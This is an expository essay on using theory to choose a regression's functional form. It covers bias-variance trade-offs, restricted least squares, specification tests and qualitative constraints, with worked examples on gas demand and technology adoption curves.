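# Using theory to choose a model's functional form: protection against overfitting, and the risk of searching until a form fits

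## Fitting a curve: bias, variance and overfitting

Forecasting from data usually begins with choosing an equation. A model's functional form is the type of equation that links the predictors to the outcome, such as a straight line, an S-shaped logistic curve or a power law. Its parameters are the numbers in that equation that still have to be estimated. A forecaster can leave nearly everything to the data by fitting an equation flexible enough to take almost any shape. Alternatively, they can work out the shape from what people already know about the subject, and use the data only to estimate a few parameters. The second approach protects against mistaking noise for signal. The danger is that someone who can think of reasons for many shapes can keep trying them until one fits.

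Suppose a gas supplier wants to forecast demand from outdoor temperature. It has records for forty winter days, each giving the temperature and the amount of gas its customers burned. Demand also depends on wind, holidays and many small things that nobody recorded, so the points scatter. The supplier could fit a straight line, demand = a + b × temperature, which has two parameters, or a ninth-degree polynomial, which adds terms from temperature squared up to the ninth power and has ten parameters. The usual way to fit either is least squares, which chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the points.

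The polynomial will fit the forty points at least as well as the line, whatever the true relationship is, because a straight line is a ninth-degree polynomial whose upper eight coefficients are zero. With noisy points, the polynomial almost always fits more closely. In-sample error, the average squared gap on the data used for fitting, is therefore a poor guide to which equation to use. The supplier cares about out-of-sample error, the same average on days outside the record. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009) observe that many articles in cognitive science, sociology and economics still treat the best fit as evidence for the best model.

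In *Evaluating Statistical Models*, Shalizi (2019) uses a simulation to show how far in-sample error can differ from error on new data. He took twenty points from the parabola y = 7x² − 0.5x, added noise with a variance of 1, and fitted polynomials of every degree from 0 (a flat line) to 9. In-sample error fell as the degree rose. He then drew 20,000 new points from the same source, and the quadratic predicted these best. The flat line and the straight line did poorly because they could not follow the curve. The higher-degree polynomials did much worse than the quadratic, despite their lower in-sample error, because their extra terms had matched noise in the first twenty points that did not recur. Fitting the noise in one sample, so that the model does worse on new data, is called overfitting.

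For any setting of the parameters, in-sample error equals the true expected error plus a random amount that depends on the sample. Least squares picks the setting with the lowest total, which tends to be low partly because the expected error is low and partly because the random amount happens to be low in that sample. In another of Shalizi's simulations, with twenty points and a single slope whose true value is 5, the best-fitting slope was 4.37. A more flexible equation has more settings to choose from, so there are more ways for one to fit well by chance.

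### Splitting the error

Shalizi's straight line had the opposite fault. It was too rigid to fit a parabola, and no amount of data would have fixed that. A little algebra lets us measure both faults on the same scale.

Fix a temperature x. Let f(x) be the true average demand at that temperature, and let demand on a new day be y = f(x) + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Write f̂(x) for the prediction of the fitted curve. This prediction depends on which forty days happened to be in the record, and another forty would have produced another curve. Now imagine repeating the whole exercise many times with fresh records, and let m(x) be the average of all the resulting predictions. The error of a single forecast is then the sum of three pieces:

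y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − f̂(x)]

Square both sides and take the average over new days and over records. The cross products drop out. The noise ε has mean zero and no connection with the old record; f(x) − m(x) is a fixed number; and m(x) − f̂(x) averages to zero, because m(x) is by definition the average of f̂(x). What remains is

expected squared error = σ² + [f(x) − m(x)]² + average of [f̂(x) − m(x)]²

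The first term is irreducible noise, which would remain even if the supplier knew the true curve. The second is the square of the bias, which is the gap between the average estimate and the truth. The third is the variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to another. The squared bias and the variance add up to the mean squared error of the estimated curve.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) derived this decomposition in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, a tutorial for neural network researchers, and discussed two extreme cases. A curve that passes through every data point has no bias at the observed points, since each observation is right on average, but its variance there equals σ². A curve drawn without consulting the data has no variance but probably a large bias. Their dilemma is that a method that assumes nothing about the curve's shape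 needs a very large sample to bring its variance down, while a method that makes strong assumptions is liable to make the wrong ones.

### What a parameter costs

For least squares with p parameters and n observations, the variance term (the variance of the fitted values, averaged over the observed points) is σ²p/n.

A flat line has one parameter, and its fitted value is the mean of the n observations, which has variance σ²/n. Each further parameter adds another σ²/n to the prediction variance, averaged over the observed points. Fund proves this in *Bias and variance for linear regression*. Let Φ be the table of predictor terms, with a row for each observation and a column for each of the p parameters. Noise in the outcomes makes the estimated parameters vary, with covariance matrix σ²(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹. A prediction at a point whose row of terms is φ therefore has variance σ²φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ. Averaging this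 over the observed rows cancels ΦᵀΦ against its inverse and leaves σ²/n times the trace of a p × p identity matrix, or pσ²/n.

The proof assumes that the noise is independent across observations and has constant variance, and that the equation is linear in its parameters. Polynomials meet the last condition even though they curve, because each coefficient only multiplies a term. For a logistic curve, the rule is only an approximation, which is better in larger samples.

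Suppose the supplier measures demand in units that make σ² = 1. Estimating the polynomial's ten parameters then adds 10/40 = 0.25 in variance, and estimating the line's two parameters adds 2/40 = 0.05. If the polynomial is flexible enough to have no bias, a line with the wrong form still forecasts better whenever its average squared bias is below 0.20, the difference between the two variances.

The supplier can't see this from the in-sample error. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) gives the expected sum of squared gaps on the fitted data as (n − p)σ² + nB, where B is the average squared bias. Dividing by n gives the in-sample row below, for a line with B = 0.10.

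| n = 40, σ² = 1 | Line (2 parameters) | Polynomial (10 parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared bias | 0.10 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Expected error on new days at the same temperatures | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| Expected in-sample error | 1.05 | 0.75 |

The polynomial fits the recorded days clearly better but predicts new days worse. Its error is 0.50 higher on new days than on the recorded ones, a gap equal to 2σ²p/n. Half of the gap arises because the fitted curve has moved away from the truth, which raises the error on new days, and half because it has moved towards the points used to score it, which lowers the error on the recorded days. *Modeling Basics* (Tibshirani and Wasserman, 2015) gives the gap for any fitting method as 2/n times the sum of the covariances between each observation and its fitted value. The gap is therefore larger for methods that follow individual points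 more closely.

Tomorrow's temperature will rarely match one already in the record, and Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares, both bias and variance are at least as high at new predictor values as at the old ones. If the predictors follow a normal distribution, the variance becomes σ²p/(n − p − 1) instead of σ²p/n. With forty observations, this raises the variance from 0.25σ² to 0.34σ² for ten predictors but leaves it at about 0.05σ² for two. Powers of a single temperature are not jointly normal, so these figures do not carry over exactly to the polynomial, but they show that σ²p/n can understate how much variance flexibility adds.

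The case for a simple but inexact form is strongest when data are scarce. With four hundred days instead of forty, the variances shrink to 0.025 and 0.005, and the line is more accurate only if its average squared bias is below 0.02. The line in the table has an average squared bias of 0.10, so it would now be the less accurate model. Geman and colleagues make the more general point that, on a fixed, finite sample, a method with a restrictive form may outperform a flexible one even when the true relationship does not have that form.

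Rosset and Tibshirani note that the variance of least squares does not depend on the true curve, so a badly wrong straight line has the same variance, 0.05, as a correct one. If the supplier refits the line every winter and gets nearly the same answer each time, that is therefore no evidence that demand follows a line.

### An identity and a tendency

The equation doesn't require bias to rise when variance falls, although textbooks usually present the two as a trade-off in which a more flexible model has less bias and more variance. Tibshirani and Wasserman even give "bias-variance tradeoff" as a second name for the equation. Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, points out that the split holds for squared error by construction, because the cross terms average to zero, and that no law makes one term large when the other is small. The curve drawn in advance, for example,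 has no variance, and if it happens to be the true curve, it has no bias either.

Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, gives a less contrived example. She simulated 100 observations with five predictors and forecast new outcomes by averaging the k nearest observations, a method that becomes less flexible as k rises. At the observed points, raising k reduced variance and increased bias, as textbooks describe, but at new points, raising k within the range 1 to 10 reduced both. A new point's nearest neighbour is some distance away and may have quite a different true value, whereas the differences partly cancel when several neighbours on different sides are averaged. Even with no noise in the outcomes, an intermediate k gave the best forecasts.

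In least squares, dropping a term from the equation always reduces the average variance at the observed points, by σ²/n, and never reduces the bias there. This is still not a strict trade-off, because the bias increases only if the term was helping the equation match the true curve. If gas demand follows a straight line in temperature, the true values of the polynomial's upper eight coefficients are zero, and removing them cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.05 while the bias stays at zero. Expected error on new days falls from 1.25 to 1.05. Shalizi's quadratic likewise won because it had the form of the true curve, not because it was a compromise between rigid and flexible curves.

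A correct functional form therefore lowers variance without adding bias, and the possibility of finding such a form makes theory attractive as a source. Geman and colleagues, writing about machine learning, similarly concluded that difficult learning tasks require carefully designed biases, and that identifying the "right" ones is a harder and more fundamental problem than learning itself.

Recht would disagree with part of this. He thinks the usual advice to keep the number of parameters small is harmful, because models with very many parameters often predict well. He recommends using error on a separate test set to choose among models that fit closely. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) offers some support, reporting that both bias and variance can fall as the number of parameters in a neural network grows. But neither point changes the arithmetic for ordinary least squares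 with fewer parameters than observations. Recht's first step is also to collect as large a data set as possible, and a supplier with forty winter days of data has already collected all it can.

The more serious difficulties are knowing whether the line is the right form and accounting for any search that led to it. Comparing in-sample fits will not reveal that the line is correct, because the polynomial's expected in-sample error is lower by 0.20 even when it is. The rule σ²p/n also counts only the parameters of a form that the forecaster chose before looking at the data. Tibshirani and Wasserman warn that an error estimate which is unbiased for any one model becomes too optimistic for the model selected for having the lowest estimate. A supplier who tries thirty different two-parameter curves and keeps the best has therefore fitted more noise than two parameters would suggest. The rule does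 not show how much more, or whether any protection against overfitting remains.

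## When a restriction lowers variance without adding bias

A restriction is a condition that the forecaster places on an equation before fitting it. For example, a supplier who fits a straight line instead of a ninth-degree polynomial has in effect set eight coefficients to zero before looking at the data. When the condition is linear in the coefficients, the forecaster can calculate exactly how much variance it removes, how much bias it adds, and how false it can be before it makes the estimates worse.

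### Restricted least squares

Write the equation as y = Φβ + ε, where Φ is the table of predictor terms used earlier, β lists the p true coefficients, and the noise ε meets the same assumptions as before. Suppose that outside knowledge suggests q conditions on the coefficients, none of which follows from the others. Together they read

Rβ = r

where R is a table with q rows and r is a list of q numbers. If the supplier's equation is demand = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t², with t for temperature, then R = (0, 0, 1) and r = 0 say that the squared term has no effect. An economist who believes that doubling capital and labour doubles output can use the same notation to make two coefficients add up to one.

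Unrestricted least squares gives the estimates b = S⁻¹Φᵀy, where S stands for ΦᵀΦ. They are unbiased and have covariance matrix σ²S⁻¹. Restricted least squares minimizes the same sum of squared gaps, but only over coefficients that satisfy the restriction. Giles and Giles (1992), in *Pre-Test Estimation and Testing in Econometrics*, give the solution as

b* = b + S⁻¹Rᵀ(RS⁻¹Rᵀ)⁻¹(r − Rb)

The last factor, r − Rb, is the amount by which the unrestricted estimates violate the restriction. The matrices in front of it adjust every coefficient whose estimation error is correlated with that violation, so fixing one coefficient usually changes others too.

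Let A = RS⁻¹Rᵀ, and let δ = Rβ − r be the amount by which the restriction is false. Substituting Φβ + ε for y gives

bias of b* = −S⁻¹RᵀA⁻¹δ

variance of b* = σ²S⁻¹ − σ²S⁻¹RᵀA⁻¹RS⁻¹

The falsehood δ appears in the bias but not in the variance. The matrix after the minus sign is positive semidefinite, so subtracting it cannot raise the variance of any coefficient or forecast, whether or not the restriction is true. The coefficients are all unbiased only if δ = 0.

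Some coefficients can remain unbiased even when the restriction is false. Dufour (2002), in *Specification errors in linear regression models*, shows that when one term is omitted, the bias in the remaining coefficients equals the omitted term's coefficient multiplied by the coefficients from regressing the omitted term on the included terms. The bias is zero if the omitted term's coefficient is zero or if the omitted term is orthogonal to all the included terms.

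Leaving out t² can bias the line's forecasts even when it does not bias the slope. Suppose the forty temperatures are evenly spaced over a range of 20 degrees, and the supplier measures t from their average. Then t² is uncorrelated with t, so omitting it does not bias the slope. But t² averages about 35, so omitting it shifts the intercept by about 35β₂ on average. If β₂ is positive, the line's forecasts are on average too high by about 35β₂ in the middle of the range and too low by about 65β₂ at either end.

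### How false a useful restriction can be

Any quantity that the supplier might want to know, such as one coefficient or mean demand at minus five degrees, is a linear combination wᵀβ for some list of weights w. To compare the two methods for that quantity, let v = A⁻¹RS⁻¹w. The formulas above then give

variance saved = σ²vᵀAv

squared bias added = (vᵀδ)²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (vᵀδ)² is at most (vᵀAv)(δᵀA⁻¹δ), and some choice of weights always reaches that maximum. The saving therefore covers the cost for every possible combination if and only if δᵀA⁻¹δ ≤ σ². Toro-Vizcarrondo and Wallace established this condition in 1968, and its usual statement relies on the noncentrality parameter

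λ = δᵀA⁻¹δ / (2σ²)

The restricted estimator's mean squared error is no higher than the unrestricted estimator's, for every linear combination of the coefficients, if and only if λ ≤ 1/2. Since σ²A is the covariance matrix of Rb, λ measures how far the restriction is from being true, relative to how precisely the data can estimate the quantities it restricts. The name comes from hypothesis testing, where λ determines how far the distribution of the usual F statistic shifts from the tabulated one when the restriction is false and the noise is normal.

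Few forecasters need an improvement in every combination. Wallace (1972), in *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression*, objected that the standard F test does not capture the trade-off between bias and variance, and he proposed two less demanding criteria. One uses the average squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients, and the other uses the same measure for mean outcomes, which is closer to what a forecaster wants. For the second, Giles and Giles give the average squared distance, totaled over the n observed points, as σ²p without the restrictions and σ²(p − q + 2λ) with them. By this criterion, the restrictions help on average whenever λ is below q/2.

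Dividing by n gives the earlier rule for how much variance a parameter adds. Each restriction lowers variance by σ²/n, and any error in the restrictions adds 2λσ²/n in squared bias. In the earlier comparison of the polynomial and the line, q was 8, n was 40, σ² was 1 and the line's average squared bias was 0.10, so λ was 2. That is below q/2 = 4, so the line forecasts better on average over the recorded temperatures. But it is above 1/2, so the polynomial estimates at least one combination of coefficients more accurately. A supplier who cares mostly about demand on the coldest day of the year should check that forecast separately.

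### Dropping one term

With a single restriction, these criteria for forecasts agree. For example, dropping the squared term from the quadratic equation imposes the restriction β₂ = 0. Then σ²A is the variance of the estimated β₂, or se², where se is its standard error. This gives λ = β₂²/(2se²), which is at most 1/2 exactly when the true β₂ is no larger in absolute value than se.

The same result follows from comparing two errors. Estimating β₂ gives a mean squared error of se², and setting it to zero gives a squared error of β₂². Since v is now a single number, setting β₂ to zero removes v²se² of variance from each forecast and adds v²β₂² of squared bias. Every forecast that changes therefore gets better if β₂² is less than se², and every one gets worse if it is greater.

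For the supplier, with forty days and σ² = 1, the quadratic curve has an average variance of 3/40 = 0.075 and no bias if the true relationship is quadratic. The line has an average variance of 0.050, plus any squared bias from dropping the quadratic term.

| True β₂, in standard errors | Squared error of β₂ when dropped, in units of se² (estimating it: 1) | Average squared error of the line (quadratic: 0.075) | Chance that a 5% test rejects β₂ = 0 |
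|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.056 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.075 | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.150 | 52% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.275 | 85% |

A slightly false form can therefore have less error than the correct one. If the true coefficient is half a standard error, the line has a quarter less error than the correct equation. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, treats this as a basic difference between testing a causal theory and forecasting. Someone testing a theory wants an equation that matches it as closely as possible, and so concentrates on reducing bias. A forecaster wants the lowest sum of squared bias and variance, and will sometimes accept a less faithful equation to get it.

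The online notes *Chapter 6 Prediction* list Shmueli's conditions under which an equation with too few terms tends to predict better: very noisy data, small omitted effects, highly correlated predictors, and a small sample or a narrow range in the omitted variables. All of them follow from the comparison between β₂ and its standard error. If z is the omitted term and ρ² is the share of its variation that the remaining terms account for, then

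se² = σ² / [n × variance of z × (1 − ρ²)]

More noise, a stronger correlation, a smaller sample and a narrower range all raise the standard error, so a small effect is more likely to fall below it. In an example in the notes, the true model had a mean squared error of 78.4 on the data used for fitting and 83.7 on new data. A model that left out relevant terms had errors of 79.4 and 82.9. The simpler model's error on new data was only about 1 per cent lower, but choosing by in-sample fit would have selected the true model.

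A false restriction loses this advantage as the sample grows. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error, so a coefficient that is half a standard error at forty days is a full standard error at 160. From then on, the supplier should estimate the squared term. A true restriction is worth imposing at any sample size, although the reduction in variance, σ²/n, eventually becomes too small to matter.

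### Why a test seldom settles the matter

The obvious way to find out whether β₂ is small enough to drop is to test it with the usual t statistic, the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. If the noise is normal with known variance, this statistic is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean equal to the true coefficient divided by the standard error. A 5% test rejects β₂ = 0 when the statistic falls outside ±1.96.

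At the break-even point, where the true coefficient is one standard error, the test rejects the restriction about 17% of the time. When the true coefficient is two standard errors, dropping the term quadruples that coefficient's squared error and doubles the average squared error of the estimated curve. Yet the test rejects the restriction only about half the time. Estimating the noise variance from forty days of data lowers both rejection rates slightly. So a supplier who keeps the line because the squared term was "not significant" has learned little about whether the line forecasts better.

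A confidence interval for the coefficient shows the same difficulty. If the estimate equals its standard error, the 95% interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96 standard errors. Dropping the term would be ideal if the true coefficient were zero, but would multiply the coefficient's expected squared error by almost nine if the true value were at the upper end. More data will eventually show whether a particular coefficient is too large to drop, but by then the forecaster can consider adding finer terms, such as a cubic, whose coefficients may be close to their own standard errors.

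Part of the problem is that the standard test checks whether β₂ is exactly zero, but the forecaster needs to know whether it exceeds its standard error. *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2009) presents a test designed for the forecaster's question, with the null hypothesis that the models with and without the extra predictor forecast equally well.

For one extra predictor and a 10% test, this raises the critical value of the squared t statistic from 2.706 to 5.217, so the absolute value of t must exceed about 2.28 instead of 1.64. They credit Trenkler and Toutenburg with an exact version from 1992, which required normal, independent noise and predictors unaffected by past outcomes. Their own version holds approximately in large samples for a wider range of economic data. Their noncentrality parameter omits the factor of one half, so its break-even value of 1 corresponds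 to λ = 1/2.

The higher threshold excludes more predictors whose effects are estimated too imprecisely to help, but it does not add information to the data. By the same normal calculation, this test would keep the squared term only 39% of the time when its true coefficient is two standard errors. Clark and McCracken also describe evidence from Torous and Valkanov that many common predictors of monthly stock returns are close to or past the point where a real effect is too weak to be useful, so a forecaster can face this problem even with long financial records.

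Adjusting the in-sample error for the number of parameters does not solve this problem either. The usual adjustment divides the sum of squared gaps by n − p instead of n. Dufour proves that when one of two equations is correct, the expected value of the adjusted error is never higher for the correct one. This helps identify the correct equation, but an incorrect one may forecast better. In the earlier example, the expected adjusted error is 1.00 for the polynomial and 1.105 for the line, even though the line has the lower expected error on new days.

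The supplier therefore has to rely mostly on knowledge from outside the sample, but the condition on λ doesn't require the line to be exact. With forty evenly spaced temperatures over 20 degrees and σ² = 1, the standard error of β₂ is about 0.005. A coefficient of that size would put demand in the middle of the range about 0.5 below the average of demand at the two ends, which is half the standard deviation of the daily noise. The supplier can ask a heating engineer whether a larger bend is plausible. If the engineer can give only a range of plausible values for β₂, dropping the term is better on average when the mean of their squares is below se².

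### When theory gives only a sign

Forecasters often know enough to impose an inequality restriction but not an equation. The supplier may be sure that wind never reduces gas demand, other things being equal, without knowing how much it raises demand. Under the usual procedure, which Wan (1992) studies in *The Sampling Performance of Inequality Restricted and Pre-Test Estimators*, the forecaster keeps the unrestricted estimate if it satisfies the inequality and otherwise moves it to the boundary, so a negative wind coefficient is replaced with zero.

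Suppose the true effect of wind is zero and the estimate is normally distributed around it. Half of all samples give a negative estimate, and replacing it with zero removes the error. The other half give a positive estimate, which is left unchanged. The mean squared error therefore falls by half, from se² to 0.5se². But the estimates now average se/√(2π), or about 0.4 standard errors, instead of zero, because the procedure removes only the negative errors.

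This restriction is true and lowers the mean squared error, but it still adds bias. Strictly speaking, only true equality restrictions add no bias.

For a single coefficient, a correct sign restriction cannot make the estimate worse in any sample. If the true value is zero or higher, the restriction replaces negative estimates with zero, which is closer to the true value. The benefit shrinks as the true effect grows, because negative estimates become rarer. If the true effect is one standard error, the mean squared error is 0.76 times the squared standard error and the bias is 0.08 standard errors. At two standard errors, the figures are 0.96 and less than 0.01.

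The restriction can also help when it is slightly false. If the true effect is on the wrong side of zero by less than about 0.84 standard errors, the restricted estimate still has a lower mean squared error than the unrestricted one. At two standard errors, its mean squared error is about four times as large as the unrestricted estimate's. This agrees with the earlier research that Wan reviews, which found that a single inequality helps if it is true or close to true. With several inequalities, the result also depends on how strongly the restricted estimates are correlated.

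Wan's own contribution was to derive the errors of the fitted values when the rest of the equation is wrong because it omits relevant predictors. He found that even a valid inequality restriction does not necessarily reduce these errors.

Suppose the supplier leaves out temperature and predicts demand from wind alone, in a region where windy winter days tend to be mild. Wind raises demand, but the best coefficient for forecasting with this equation may be negative, because wind now also stands in for mild weather. If it is, raising the coefficient to zero brings it closer to wind's true effect but makes the forecasts worse, and fixing it at its true positive value makes them worse still. Wan notes that Mittelhammer obtained a result in line with this for exact restrictions in 1984. The guarantee that a true equality restriction adds no bias also depends on the unrestricted equation having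 the right form.

### Testing a form against a flexible curve

Comparing a line with a quadratic can reveal only the kind of curvature that a squared term picks up. A forecaster without a particular alternative in mind can compare the chosen form with a curve that is free to take almost any shape. Shalizi (2024), in *Testing Parametric Regression Specifications with Nonparametric Regression*, explains how to do this by simulation. A parametric form has a fixed number of parameters, as a line does. A nonparametric method leaves the shape to the data; his example is a kernel smoother, which predicts by averaging nearby observations and gives the closest ones the most weight. The test has four steps:

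1. Fit the parametric form and the smoother to the data, and subtract the smoother's in-sample error from the form's.
2. Create an artificial data set in which the fitted form is true, by keeping the recorded predictor values and adding random noise to the form's predictions.
3. Fit both again to the artificial data, choosing the smoother's settings afresh, and record the difference in their in-sample errors.
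4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is one plus the number of artificial differences that exceed the real one, divided by one plus the number of repetitions.

The artificial data sets show how large the smoother's in-sample advantage tends to be when the smoother is only fitting noise. A much larger advantage on the real data is evidence against the form.

Shalizi first tried the test on 300 points from the curve y = log(1 + x), with x between 0 and 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. A straight line looked adequate and accounted for 81% of the variance. Its in-sample error was 0.0311, against 0.0240 for the smoother. None of 200 artificial data sets produced a difference that large, so the p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005, and he rejected the line. When he generated the data from a straight line instead, the difference was 0.0013 and the p-value was 0.14, so he had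 no good reason to reject the line.

As Shalizi points out, a high p-value can mean that the form is very close to the truth, but it can also mean that there are too few data to tell or that the forecaster was unlucky with the sample. The test loses power as the number of predictors grows, because the smoother needs much of the data to find the general shape of the relationship. When there are many predictors, he suggests comparing the form with an additive model, which fits a separate flexible curve for each predictor and sums the curves. But such a model cannot represent an interaction, so the test may miss cases where the effect of wind depends on temperature.

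Sang, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Spectral Regularization for Regression Specification Testing*, measure how wrong a form is by the average squared distance between the true curve and the form's best approximation to it. A test's detection boundary describes how large that distance must be, at a given sample size, for the test to have a set chance of finding any departure in a specified class. The test can easily miss smaller departures.

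Tests also differ in which kinds of misfit they detect well. Sang and colleagues show that one established test, built from weighted products of the residuals, gives little weight to certain patterns of misfit. They correct the weighting with extra predictor values, which need no matching outcomes, so a supplier with forty days of demand data could also use years of temperature records.

A form that fails the test can still forecast well. In another simulation, Shalizi made the true curve almost straight between 0 and 3 and compared a straight line with a smoother at sample sizes from 5 to 1,000. The line had the wrong form, but it predicted new outcomes slightly better than the smoother until the sample size approached 500.

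Passing the test also does not provide the outside knowledge that made the restriction worth considering. Shalizi argues that scientific theories are sometimes precise enough to determine a functional form, which is one of his reasons for using parametric models. But he adds that scientists often write down linear theories they do not believe, because linear relationships are the only kind they know how to estimate. A line chosen for that reason gives the supplier no information about how large β₂ might be.

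## Building a functional form from qualitative knowledge

Forecasters usually know something about a relationship before they see any data, but seldom as an equation. The gas supplier knows that cold weather raises demand, that demand can't be negative and that boilers have a maximum output. It can turn such facts into a functional form by listing them, translating each into a mathematical condition, discarding every family of equations that breaks a condition, and estimating the parameters of a family that remains. It should write the list before looking at the data, because someone who has already seen which curve fits can easily think of reasons for it.

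### From facts to conditions

Let D(t, n) be average daily demand at temperature t from n similar customers.

| What the supplier knows | Condition on D | A form that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody burns a negative amount of gas | D ≥ 0 | A falling straight line, once the weather is warm enough |
| Warmer weather never raises demand | ∂D/∂t ≤ 0 | A quadratic that turns upwards within the range of temperatures |
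| Customers cook and heat water even on warm days | D/n settles at a positive floor as t rises | An exponential curve that falls to zero |
| Boilers have a maximum output | D/n levels off as t falls | A straight line |
| Twice as many customers burn twice as much gas | D(t, 2n) = 2D(t, n) | D = a + bt + cn |
| Celsius and Fahrenheit readings must give the same forecasts | A change of scale alters only the parameters | A power law, D = at^b |

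The power law fails because its shape depends on where the temperature scale puts zero. One family that meets all six conditions is

D = n[c + h / (1 + e^((t − m)/s))]

where c, h and s are positive. This is a falling logistic curve with four parameters: the warm-weather floor c, the extra demand h in extreme cold, the temperature m halfway between the two, and s, which sets how gradual the change is.

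A straight line for demand per customer, D = n(a + bt), breaks three of the conditions, but perhaps only at temperatures outside the winter record. Within that record, demand may stay well above zero, and the weather may never be warm enough for demand to reach its floor or cold enough for it to reach the boilers' limit. With forty days and σ² = 1, the logistic curve's two extra parameters would add about 0.05 to the variance. A supplier who forecasts only winter days may therefore do better with the line, but one who forecasts the whole year cannot use it. So the supplier also has to decide at which temperatures each condition must hold.

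An equality, such as the condition on the number of customers, leaves less to estimate because the supplier now needs only demand per customer. An inequality, such as ∂D/∂t ≤ 0, keeps all the parameters but rules out some of their values. Parmeter, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Estimation and Inference Under Economic Restrictions*, write both kinds as l(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ u(x). Here g is either the predicted outcome or its slope with respect to one predictor, and the bounds l and u may vary with the predictors x. Setting l equal to u gives an equality. As examples of inequalities, a predicted probability must lie between 0 and 1, and a curve that never falls must have a slope of at least 0.

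### The spread of a technology

Some relationships involve feedback, meaning that today's level affects tomorrow's change. It is then easier to put the conditions on the growth rate and derive the curve from them.

Suppose a new milking machine is spreading among the farms of a district. Let N be the number of farms that use it and K the number that ever will, which nobody knows yet. Farmers learn about the machine from its users, so it can't spread if there are none. Farmers who have the machine keep it. As it spreads, each user finds fewer farmers left to persuade, so growth per user falls, and growth stops when N reaches K. If G(N) stands for the growth rate dN/dt, these facts become:

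- G(0) = 0 and G(K) = 0
- G(N) > 0 whenever N is between 0 and K
- G(N)/N falls as N rises

The conditions rule out a constant growth rate, because growth would never stop, and exponential growth, G = rN, because growth per user would never fall. They also rule out G = r(K − N), because the machine would spread even without users.

The simplest remaining option is for growth per user to fall in a straight line, from r when the machine is new to zero at K:

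dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

This equation also follows from a mechanism. Suppose each user shows the machine to r farmers a year, picked at random from the K who might want it, and those who don't yet have one buy it. A share 1 − N/K of those farmers have no machine, so each user adds r(1 − N/K) new users a year.

To solve the equation, put everything that contains N on one side:

dN/N + dN/(K − N) = r dt

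Integrating gives ln[N/(K − N)] = rt + constant. If N₀ farms have the machine at time zero, rearranging gives the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + Ae^(−rt)), where A = (K − N₀)/N₀

The growth rate rN(1 − N/K) is highest where its slope with respect to N is zero. That slope is r(1 − 2N/K), so growth is fastest at N = K/2.

Nothing in the list of facts requires growth per user to fall in a straight line. It could fall with the logarithm of N instead:

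dN/dt = rN ln(K/N)

Let u = ln(K/N). Then du/dt = −(1/N)(dN/dt) = −ru, so u shrinks by the same percentage every year. Substituting back gives the Gompertz curve:

N(t) = K exp(−be^(−rt)), where b = ln(K/N₀)

This curve also has a plausible mechanism. Growth per user equals ru, so the curve would arise if users' enthusiasm for recommending the machine faded at a constant rate. The slope of the growth rate is now r[ln(K/N) − 1], which is zero at N = K/e, about 37% of the ceiling.

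Both equations meet every condition on the list, and both give S-shaped curves with three parameters. But if adoption grows fastest when 100 farms have the machine, the logistic curve implies that 200 farms will eventually use it, while the Gompertz curve implies about 272.

The data may not show which curve is right until long after the peak. If growth peaks at 20 farms a year, the two curves stay within about one farm of each other for two years on either side of the peak. Ten years after the peak, they are at 196 and 237 farms.

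These two curves are not the only candidates. They belong to a larger family,

dN/dt = (r/θ)N[1 − (N/K)^θ]

which is logistic when θ = 1 and approaches the Gompertz equation as θ approaches zero. Growth peaks at N = K(1 + θ)^(−1/θ), and every value of θ above −1 meets the same conditions.

| θ | Share of the ceiling at which growth peaks | Ceiling if growth peaks at 100 farms |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 400 |
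| Close to 0 (Gompertz) | 37% | 272 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 225 |
| 1 (logistic) | 50% | 200 |
| 2 | 58% | 173 |

Any ceiling above 100 is possible with a suitable θ. The list of facts rules out many growth curves, but it barely limits the ceiling, which is the number a forecaster is most likely to want. Estimating θ from the data would add a fourth parameter, which early observations could hardly determine.

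More outside knowledge would help. If an agricultural register lists only 250 dairy farms in the district, the ceiling cannot be 272. Knowing how many farmers one user could persuade in a year would also help, because growth per user never exceeds r on the logistic curve but rises without limit on the Gompertz curve as N approaches zero. Qualitative knowledge generally narrows the choice of functional form but rarely settles it.

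### Imposing the shape without the equation

A forecaster who can defend the conditions but not a particular equation can impose the conditions alone, as shape restrictions. For example, the forecaster might require that a curve never rise but leave its equation open.

*Measuring the price responsiveness of gasoline demand* (Blundell, Horowitz and Parey, 2012) applied this approach to 5,254 American households from a 2001 travel survey. Economists often relate the logarithm of gasoline purchases to the logarithms of price and income. In this log-log form, a 1% rise in price changes demand by the same percentage at every price and income. Blundell and colleagues point out that economic theory does not justify this or any other specific equation.

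Theory does provide an inequality. Let g(p, y) be the gasoline bought at price p by a household with income y. The Slutsky condition is

∂g/∂p + g × ∂g/∂y ≤ 0

If the price of a gallon rises by one dollar, a household that buys g gallons changes its purchases by about ∂g/∂p. The rise also costs the household about g dollars, and refunding that money would change purchases by a further g × ∂g/∂y. The sum of these two changes is the response to a refunded price rise, and it cannot be positive if the household always chooses what it likes best among the things it can afford.

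The researchers first estimated demand with a kernel smoother. In places the estimated curves sloped upwards, implying that higher prices led households to buy more gasoline. They attributed this to sampling error and estimated the curves again under the Slutsky condition. An ordinary smoother gives every household the same starting weight, 1/n, and then adjusts for distance. The researchers changed these starting weights as little as possible until the curve met the condition at every point on a grid of prices and incomes.

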